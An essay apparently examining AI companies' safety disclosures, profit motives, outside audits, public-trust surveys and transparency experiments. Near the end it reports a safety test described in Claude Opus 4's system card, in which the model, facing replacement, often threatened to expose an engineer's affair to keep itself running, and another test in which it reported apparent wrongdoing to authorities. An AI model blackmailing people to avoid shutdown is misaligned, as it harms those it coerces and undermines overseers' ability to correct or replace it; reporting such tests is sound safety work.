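A company can mislead readers by publishing only its favorable results, even if each one is accurate. Suppose it runs 20 safety tests and its model fails four. If it publishes only the other 16, readers will think the model did better than it did. A company can guard against this selective disclosure by announcing beforehand which tests it will run and promising to publish all the results. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register a trial before it starts.

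Unflattering disclosures are usually better evidence of a company's motives than flattering ones, although a warning that a model is dangerous can also serve as advertising. OpenAI had much less to gain from admitting that it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic likewise had little to gain commercially from reporting that a model was less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

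Critics accuse companies of ethics washing when they use the language of ethics to help their reputation but make decisions on other grounds. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for that language in what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on its website contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 mentioned ethics in the text.

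These counts show that OpenAI prefers to talk about safety, and Wilfley and colleagues argue that the choice of words affects which risks get attention. But the counts are poor evidence of ethics washing. A company that hardly ever uses the word "ethics" isn't using it to improve its reputation, and an article about preventing harm to children is about ethics whether or not the word appears. OpenAI could be using "safety" to improve its reputation, but a researcher would have to compare what the company wrote with what it did to find out.

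De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how three chatbot companies presented authority and responsibility in 75 safety documents. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable. In their view, the companies come across as careful stewards while limiting outside oversight. Such a study relies heavily on interpretation, and De and colleagues approach the documents as critics of corporate power. Still, anyone can check the point about accountability by seeing whether a document names someone who would have to answer for a bad decision. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch, for example, names nobody.

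### What an outside audit adds

An auditor can check whether a company's claims are true and whether it has left out anything important. This matters for unravelling, which works only if companies can prove what they say. An audit also gives the public something to rely on when the evidence has to stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting a team from the evaluator METR work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

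METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an outside review can reveal even when the company can redact it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether they depended on the removed information.

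Readers of the report therefore know that something was left out, and roughly what, which is much better than an unmarked omission. But they can't do what O'Neill would want, which is to assess the evidence for themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks people shouldn't rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR's candour about these ties counts in its favour but doesn't remove them. Anthropic could revoke METR's access, though doing so after a critical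 report would look very bad.

Money creates a more familiar conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm, and will pay it. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it is building a new business in which Anthropic is an early customer, and it also earns money by helping other companies adopt AI.

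Audits can be badly wrong when companies choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

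The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. An AI auditor who wants to please a client could choose the more favorable of two reasonable interpretations without falsifying any data. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

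Even an honest auditor needs someone to act on the findings. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a launch. It can publish its findings, which might embarrass the company into changing course, but the critics who objected when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause could also apply that kind of pressure.

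Auditors could still help readers judge motives, because they can check whether a company really made a sacrifice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down. According to Anthropic, embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how it builds and deploys its models and talk directly to employees. With that access, they could find out whether pretraining had been due to start in November, what Anthropic did with the spare computing power, and whether anyone had argued for three months instead of six weeks.

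## What the public believes about AI companies and profit

Many people have judged AI companies' motives from outside, without the access that might let an internal auditor learn how much money mattered to a launch. When they complain that the companies are only in it for the money, they could mean that the companies want a profit this year, a good return for investors or personal wealth for the staff. They could also mean that a company wants revenue to pay for its mission, or that it fears losing to a rival. These motives often lead to the same decision, but checking each one requires different evidence.

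### How a company can lose money and still want it

This year's profit is the easiest of these to check but the least informative, because a company can go from profit to loss in one quarter without any change in its motives. Anthropic had an operating profit (revenue minus running costs) of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue rose to $17 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), but its costs rose faster.

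OpenAI had a much larger loss. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

A business can lose money every year and still exist only to make its owners rich. Suppose a chain of coffee shops loses $1 million a year for five years while it opens branches, and the owners then sell it for $50 million. They end up $45 million ahead. Investors in AI developers are making the same kind of bet. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That makes sense only if the company expects to grow enormously.

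Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's largest reported loss, about $80 billion, came from its own rising share price. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that could later turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made the company record this gain for investors as a loss. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion.

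A company's accounts also show little about what its staff hope to gain. An engineer whose shares are worth $5 million has a reason to favour an early launch even if the company never pays a dividend. Greg Brockman has a much stronger reason, since his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion. Some people at these companies plan to give most of the money away, and Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, they will have far less to spend on themselves, but they still have an incentive to launch early because it could increase the amount they can donate.

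A company that wants revenue only to pay for its mission should care less about money once it has enough, but it is hard to say when an AI developer reaches that point. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which does not seem like plenty compared with its computing bill.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its business will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. Fear of rivals is a different motive from greed. A company driven mainly by that fear would welcome a law that slowed all developers equally, whereas one that simply wanted as much money as possible would usually fight it. Supporting such a law is therefore some evidence of fear over greed, though weaker evidence if the law would hurt smaller competitors more, as David Sacks says Amodei's proposals would.

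### Legal duties besides profit

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted legal forms that let directors give up some profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that a public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Axios thought this could lead some investors to discount the stock, and a discount would cost the owners money.

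However, the duty is weaker than it sounds. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives directors wide freedom to decide the right balance. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A patient whose hospital was attacked with the help of an AI model couldn't sue under this law. Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose, but only to its shareholders.

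Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. Neither that share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits, but the founders also own ordinary shares that do. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

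OpenAI took a similar form in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and at the time owned about 26% of it. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general that on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This goes further than the ordinary duty to balance the two.

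On paper, then, money should play no part in the OpenAI board's safety decisions. But the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so its charitable work depends on the company's commercial success. Staff also settle most safety questions long before they reach a board. The rule would have covered a board vote on the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but OpenAI's account of that launch doesn't mention such a vote.

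### What a prospectus has to reveal

American securities law requires a company to disclose far more about money than any AI law requires it to disclose about safety. A company selling shares to the public must publish audited accounts, its plans for the money it raises, its top executives' pay, and the stakes held by its directors and largest shareholders. It must also disclose significant deals with its own insiders and the main risks to the investment. Investors can sue if it misstates or omits a fact that a reasonable investor would think important. The regulator does not vouch for these disclosures, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that nobody in government has judged its accuracy.

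Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. About 97% were new shares sold by the company, and the rest were being sold by existing shareholders. At the midpoint of that range, the company would receive about $59 billion and the selling shareholders less than $2 billion. The sale was therefore mainly a way to raise money for the business rather than for insiders to cash out, although a listing also makes it easier for them to sell later.

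The law has no comparable requirement for ethics. Suppose the company in the tax chatbot example were about to sell shares. It would have to warn investors about the illegal deductions if they could lead to ruinous lawsuits. If the likely cost were small, it could leave them out, however strongly its testers had objected. It would never have to report the argument between the testers and the head of product solely because it was about right and wrong.

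In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The description of the filing is fair, but a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. Anthropic publishes its assessments of the danger to others in its risk reports.

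A prospectus can also make a company look more commercial than it is. In a blog post, a developer gains by appearing to put safety before revenue, but investors may pay less for a company that promises to do that. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He may be wrong, since the filing could equally be more honest than the company's blog posts. A reader who wants to know the company's priorities can read what it tells both the public and investors, and look for sacrifices that it admits to investors.

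### How few people trust the companies

Few people will ever read a prospectus, and surveys show that most Americans distrust AI companies anyway. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest recent survey, the Anthropic Public Record, which the polling company YouGov carried out online. The Pew Research Center has asked about AI companies (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) and about the leaders of technology companies (Ludwig, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers all kinds of businesses that use AI, not just those that develop it.

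| Survey | People and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Trusting AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 American adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none |
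| Gallup | American adults, 2026 | Trusting businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Ludwig | American adults, November 2026 | Confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests | 33% have confidence |

In a survey sponsored by Anthropic, people trusted AI companies less than any other institution listed, below the federal government at 20% and far below independent experts at 43%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust, so its sponsorship is not much of a worry here. The survey also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and let people choose up to three answers. The most popular were making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%).

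The ranking depends on the question asked. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey in which the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whom they trust to *use* AI responsibly. The share who trusted AI companies was 14 points smaller than the share who didn't, but for the federal government the gap was 28 points. Someone might reasonably think that AI companies know how to use their own product and still not want them to decide how society develops it.

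People also view AI products differently from the companies that make them. When Morning Consult asked Americans about ten leading AI brands, including Gemini and OpenAI, trust exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 percentage points in April 2026. Around three quarters had never heard of Anthropic or had no opinion of it. Many of the people who told Anthropic's pollsters that they didn't trust AI companies were therefore presumably judging the industry and knew little about Anthropic, which paid for the survey.

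Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys about AI itself and finds that many people choose the middle option when they can, including 37% in a recent Pew survey. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, though the wording affected the size of the gap.

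Trust is clearly low, but surveys differ on whether it is falling. Gallup's figure for trust in businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of respondents did not have much confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026. That share was nearly the same in both parties in 2024, but by 2026 it had fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats. A company that published a frank account of its debates would be addressing two audiences whose views are diverging for reasons that may have little to do with the company.

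Many people outside America dislike AI companies too. About three in five Britons are not fans of them, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). But people in many other countries are much friendlier. Laughlin puts ChatGPT's net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, at 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT in all of these countries, so knowing that the company sells it doesn't automatically make people suspicious of the company.

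### What people think the companies want

Questions about trust reveal little about what people think motivates a company, because people can distrust a company for being careless, incompetent or foreign. Two American surveys in 2026 included more direct questions about motive.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18 and 19 June, about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry.

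| Which best reflects your view of these proposals? | Share |
|---|---|
| Primarily designed to benefit the companies | 43% |
| Equally motivated by public interest and company self-interest | 15% |
| Primarily designed to protect the public | 9% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 33% |

Excluding respondents who were unsure, 64% thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit and 13% mainly for the public's. This is the best available evidence that Americans suspect companies of self-interest even when they ask for rules that would bind them. The answer chosen by the 64% mentioned shaping regulations to favour established companies, so many people shared Sacks's suspicion months before he voiced it about Amodei's plan.

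The question has weaknesses, though. It covers proposals from many companies, and people who had never heard of any of them could still answer. It also refers to self-interest in general, which includes power and survival as well as profit. Someone who believed that a company favoured a rule because it feared being driven out of business by a less careful rival could reasonably have picked either of the first two answers.

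The other survey, which CBS News and YouGov conducted between 13 and 15 May, asked 2,064 American adults about possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and let them attribute several motives to the companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine, and to make people's tasks simpler.

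Some people must have believed in both selfish and generous motives, since more than half chose each. Verasight's question, which allowed only one answer, would have hidden much of this overlap. The article doesn't mention profit as a possible reason, but replacing workers is close to a profit motive, because employers will pay for an AI system that costs less than a salary.

In the Morning Consult survey, 31% agreed that AI companies "prioritize profit over the public good", about as many as said they were moving too fast. Respondents ticked statements on a long list, so the other 69% did not necessarily think the companies put the public first, and some may have had no view. This format can make a belief look rarer than it is. On the same survey's list of favourable statements, only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting harm, 13% that they were upfront about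 risks, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy.

Young adults especially distrust the leaders of AI companies. A poll for CNBC asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, and that 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the best-rated of the nine.

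People who are suspicious of AI companies still want information from them. Verasight found that 89% of adults supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 55% who strongly supported it. Independent reviews before release also had 89% support. But the question didn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower products or the release of secrets useful to attackers, and few people object to more information when it has no apparent downside. The question also covered only test results, and no one has shown similar support for publishing companies' internal debates.

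### Suspicion of profit in general

Some of this suspicion probably has nothing to do with AI. In *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (2017), the psychologists Amit Bhattacharjee, Jason Dana and Jonathan Baron ran seven studies of how Americans think about profit. In the first two, participants judged real companies and industries, and tended to see the more profitable ones as worse for society. This alone proves little about bias against profit, because some profitable industries, such as tobacco, do a lot of harm.

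The third study dealt with that problem by using invented organisations. Some participants read that an organisation was for-profit and others that it was non-profit, and the first group thought it did more harm. In the fourth study, participants thought an invented firm could become more profitable in the long run by doing more harm to society.

People seem to easily understand how a company can profit by hurting others but overlook how it can profit by pleasing them. The last three studies tested this explanation. Prompting people to think about a company's long-run incentives, such as its need to keep customers, made their view of profit less negative, while prompting them to think about the short run made no difference.

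Developers have a commercial reason to behave well when the people they could harm are also their customers, since a model that deceived its users would drive them away. This doesn't protect people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients have no business to take elsewhere. The public's suspicion of profit may therefore be too harsh about a chatbot's ordinary faults, but about right for the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

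A general dislike of profit also can't explain why people dislike some industries much more than others. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular in Britain than AI firms. Among 198 categories of American brands, Laughlin ranks AI tenth for distrust, just behind hard seltzers. Businesses in nearly all these categories seek profit, so AI's position must depend partly on what people think of AI.

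The public thinks the people who make AI are reckless. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a national survey in which Americans rated scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence and, in particular, thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Their views didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more familiar.

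This complaint is about judgement rather than greed, since a researcher with no financial motive could still release something dangerous by accident. The survey was about scientists, so it may not describe what people think of executives. But if people have the same doubt about companies, a developer that proved its good intentions would still need to show competence, for example with a record of risks it predicted correctly.

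### How accurate these beliefs are

Public records support the belief that people at AI companies stand to make a great deal of money from them, and that the companies want to replace some human work. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines the technology it is trying to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company thinks this would benefit everyone, but the definition also gives people reason to expect a threat to jobs.

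Most American adults in the Markkula Center's 2023 poll thought that AI companies were not considering ethics. Taken literally, that belief is mistaken. OpenAI's founders were discussing the danger to humanity in 2017, and Amodei told his staff in 2025 that he was unhappy about enriching dictators. People could fairly say that the companies consider ethics and then do what makes money, which is a more damaging accusation and harder to check.

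This year's accounts also don't show how much an AI company cares about money, because they don't measure what its investors and staff hope to own in ten years. So the companies' losses are not evidence that they don't care about money, nor is Anthropic's brief profit evidence that it had put money first. No survey has measured how many people make either mistake.

No one can check from public records whether the 43% in Verasight's survey are right. A reader can work out who would gain from a proposed rule, but a rule that helps Anthropic might also protect the public, and the people who proposed it may have wanted both. The belief that the companies are seeking power is also hard to check. Anthropic's prospectus shows that its founders kept control of the company, but they might have done so to enrich themselves or to stop shareholders from forcing them to cut safety work. Readers can't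 tell which without a record of what the founders said when they designed that arrangement, so the third of Americans who told Verasight they weren't sure gave the most defensible answer.

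## Whether disclosure changes what people believe

Many Americans are unsure what motivates AI companies, and a company might hope to change that by telling them more. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether showing people a developer's internal debates has this effect. The closest experiments are about companies that explain their technology, businesses that talk about profit, and public bodies that make their decisions more transparent.

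### Invented AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to rate invented AI companies. Each description had five one-line statements, covering the company's explanations of its technology, its attitude to society and customers, the standards it followed, its training data and the reliability of its product. Each statement had a good, a middling and a bad version. After some practice, each participant rated 27 companies.

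A company described with the bad version of every line scored about 2.9. Giving full explanations of how its technology worked raised its score by 1.82 points, more than any other item on the list, while selective explanations raised it by 0.87. Thinking about the benefits to society and listening to customers added 1.52 points, but a product that could handle many complex situations added only 0.14. When participants later chose between pairs of companies that each had one good line, they picked the one with full explanations 72% of the time.

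The participants never saw any of these explanations, so they can't have been reacting to what they learned about the technology. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others in society to evaluate the technology for them. That expectation is reasonable if experts do evaluate it, but it also means a company could gain trust by publishing documents nobody reads. Participants also had little reason to doubt that the explanations existed, because the researchers presented this as a fact, whereas a real developer has to make the claim about itself.

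Selective explanations raised trust nearly half as much as full ones did. A company that chooses what to explain can leave out the facts that reflect worst on it, but most participants apparently still preferred it to one that explained nothing.

For *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) wrote two versions of a blog post from an invented company, BrightPathAI, to show to people. The open version described the data used to train the company's models, discussed their known limitations, linked to user forums, and explained how an independent ethics board oversaw the work. The vague version praised the product and made general promises about responsible innovation.

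The 270 American and 275 Chinese participants each read one version, then answered questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how ready they felt to use the company's product. This measure combined understanding with approval, since it covered both whether people knew what the product was for and whether they wanted to learn more about it.

The open post made people in both countries more willing to use the product. Xu and Dong estimated how much of this effect came from people's impressions of the company.

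| Effect of the open post on readiness | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Through the impression that the company gave substantial information | +0.55 | +0.91 |
| Through the impression that it was accountable | +0.26 | +0.39 |
| Through the impression that it let people participate | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Remaining direct effect | −0.31 | −0.14 (not significant) |
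| Sum | +0.66 | +1.42 |

The negative American figure means that, among Americans with equally good impressions of the company, those who had read the open post were slightly less ready to use its product. The post's discussion of limitations may have put some readers off, though the experiment didn't test this. If so, the better impression of the company that candour gave Americans more than made up for this effect.

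The overall effect is more certain than this breakdown. Xu and Dong randomly assigned which post people read, but they couldn't assign the impressions people formed. Someone who liked the product for another reason might also have rated the company as more accountable.

Americans rated the open post 5.86 out of 7 for transparency and the vague post 4.54, which is still above the middle of the scale. They had no way to check whether BrightPathAI had an ethics board, so a dishonest company could have published the same open post and gained just as much from it.

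Both experiments used companies with no past, which removes one of the main reasons people doubt real companies, a limitation Xu and Dong acknowledge. Neither experiment showed participants a disagreement among a company's staff or asked whether they thought the company was acting for profit. Participants in Xu and Dong's experiment could therefore have rated BrightPathAI as open and accountable while believing it cared only about money.

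### Talking about profit

Other researchers have asked directly about companies' motives, though not those of AI companies. Barcellos and Emett (2025), in *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, studied the belief that companies are driven by self-interest and will exploit people without regard for ethics or the law. Americans in their survey estimated that 47% of public companies had to correct their accounts in 2023, whereas about 6% do in a typical year.

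In one experiment, 297 Americans read quotations from executives at three unnamed companies. About half read that the companies worked only for their shareholders, and the rest read that the companies also worked for employees, communities and the environment. Average cynicism about such companies was 4.14 on a five-point scale in the shareholder-only group and 2.74 in the other group. A similar experiment with 300 people found a smaller gap, 3.51 against 2.60.

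Nobody in these experiments read neutral quotations, so it is unclear whether the generous statements lowered cynicism or the statements about shareholders raised it. In Barcellos and Emett's survey, cynicism about public companies in general averaged 3.18. If participants in the first experiment started at that level, the statements about shareholders caused most of the gap. But in another of their experiments, cynicism about large companies averaged 3.72, and that starting point would mean the generous statements caused most of it. Few AI developers would claim to care only about profit, so they would need to know whether a generous statement lowers cynicism more than saying nothing.

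Any company could easily make these generous statements. One executive described the company's business as "improving the state of the world", from which readers learn almost nothing about what it does. People who became less cynical after reading this approved of the company more but hardly understood it better. AI developers have made similar statements for years, and many Americans still suspect them of self-interest. Such statements may therefore have much less effect on people who already have an opinion of a company.

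A company could instead admit that it has something to gain. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier's *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003) tested how consumers respond to such an admission when a company supports a good cause that also helps its business. People judged the company most harshly when its own benefit was obvious but it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Admitting the benefit reduced their scepticism, which suggests that they objected more to the pretence than to the self-interest.

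This fits Barcellos and Emett's results better than it might appear, because their generous executives said they served other people as well as shareholders. Anthropic does something similar in Claude's constitution when it describes commercial success as central to its mission. Forehand and Grier's findings suggest that readers should respond better to this than to a claim to care only about humanity, particularly from a company whose founders own valuable shares. However, a company could admit to a little self-interest to hide a lot of it, and readers who rewarded the admission would be making a mistake.

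Admitting a conflict of interest can also make the conflict worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found this in an experiment they describe in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of the coins in a jar after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

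Advisers who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew distrusted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or exaggerated to offset the distrust they expected.

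An AI developer that openly admits it needs revenue might likewise feel it has done its duty, and then let revenue influence its safety decisions more. The comparison is loose, because the advisers were strangers in a laboratory with no reputation to protect, while developers expect people to check their conduct against their past statements. But the experiment is a good reason to judge an admission also by its effect on the company's conduct, which may matter more than how the audience feels about it.

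### Published reasons and open meetings

Mansbridge distinguished between giving reasons for a decision and letting people watch it being made. Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam compared the two in an experiment in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). People read about representatives making a decision at a school and judged how acceptable the procedure was.

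Openness made the procedure more acceptable, but the representatives could also gain acceptance by deciding behind closed doors and carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Opening the discussion worked better only when the representatives came close to an ideal of democratic debate, in which people listen to each other and argue on the merits.

Few launch meetings at AI companies would look like that. At the invented tax company, for example, the discussion was partly about lost sales. A developer that wanted only approval would therefore do better to publish its reasons and keep the meeting private, but the reasons are also what a company can most easily make look better than they were.

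This finding may not hold for a distrusted company. The representatives in the experiment did not stand to get rich from their decision, so readers had less cause to doubt the reasons they gave. People who think a developer cares only about money might dismiss its reasons and be more impressed by a record of the meeting. The record might instead confirm their suspicions, and the school experiment can't show which would happen.

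The effect of openness also depends on the subject of the decision. In another experiment published in 2014, de Fine Licht found that openness did less to improve people's view of decisions that involved trade-offs with human life and well-being. Many people consider it taboo to set a price on such things, even though hospitals and road planners have to do it. If an AI developer published its estimates of how many people a model might harm and how much revenue an early launch would bring, readers might be appalled even if the company had weighed the two sensibly.

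In *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2023), a meta-analysis, Qiushi Wang and Zhuo Guan combined the results of dozens of studies of government and found that, on average, transparency had a small positive effect on trust. This average can include some disclosures that raised trust and others that lowered it, so a developer can learn little from it about the effect of publishing a particular argument. The studies were also of governments, which people may distrust for different reasons than they distrust companies.

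### Why admitting to AI use is a different matter

*The transparency dilemma* (2025), a well-known paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, seems to contradict much of this. It reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less as a result. For example, students trusted a professor less after learning that he had used AI for grading.

These experiments test what happens when someone reveals a practice that the audience dislikes, so people may be reacting to the practice rather than to its disclosure. Schilke and Reimann's results therefore don't show that people would trust an AI developer less for explaining how it makes decisions, since people already know that the company works with AI.

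They also found that people lost more trust in someone when a third party exposed that person's AI use than when the person admitted it. Someone deciding whether to disclose it has to consider the chance of being found out. If the same is true of companies, a developer that expects its internal arguments to become public in a lawsuit may do better to publish them first.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that the amount of detail can also matter. They gave 40 people news articles written with the help of AI. Some articles had no notice of this, some had a one-line notice, and others had a longer notice describing what the AI had done and how human editors had checked it. The longer notice lowered readers' trust and made them less willing to subscribe, but the one-line notice did neither.

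About two thirds of the participants nevertheless said they preferred the longer notice. Both notices, especially the longer one, also made people more likely to check an article's sources. Readers who check sources have a better chance of finding out whether an article is true, even if an editor might count the lost subscriptions as a failure. The study was small and wasn't about AI companies, but it suggests that people who ask a company for more information may not like the company better once they have it.

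### The blackmail headlines

Anthropic saw how people can react to a real disclosure when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its 120-page system card described a safety test in which the model worked for a made-up company and learned from the company's emails that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running.

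Goldman (2025) collected some of the reactions in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. Headlines warned that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, people criticised Anthropic over another test, in which the model had reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Some said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

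People who read the card knew that the engineer did not exist and that the testers had designed the situation to force the model to choose between shutdown and manipulation. Someone who saw only a headline might have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real employee. The same disclosure could therefore inform some people, misinform others, and lead both groups to trust Anthropic less. Those who read the card would have a better reason, because a model that blackmails someone in a test might do something similar outside it.

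Goldman worried that other companies would disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform products, had told her before the launch that sharing safety standards pressured every developer to improve. Both effects are possible, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why a company had left an alarming result out of its system card. Anthropic kept publishing unflattering results, including in its September 2026 system card.

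The reactions Goldman describes also came from people who chose to post about the test. Readers who thought the company had done well to look for the problem had less reason to post. Only a poll could show which response was more common.

### Whether warnings cause distrust

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI. Amodei disagreed and attributed the hostility to a much older distrust of companies and governments (Fortune, 2026). He said that his essays gave equal space to benefits and risks, and that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He also claimed that, for winning trust, being honest about risks was "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them.

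Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Amodei makes the whole AI industry sound unsafe by constantly associating Anthropic with safety. Airlines, by contrast, were avoiding images of mountains, night flights and maintenance work in their advertising by the 1930s, since any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security. Then, in 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie and killed 270 people.

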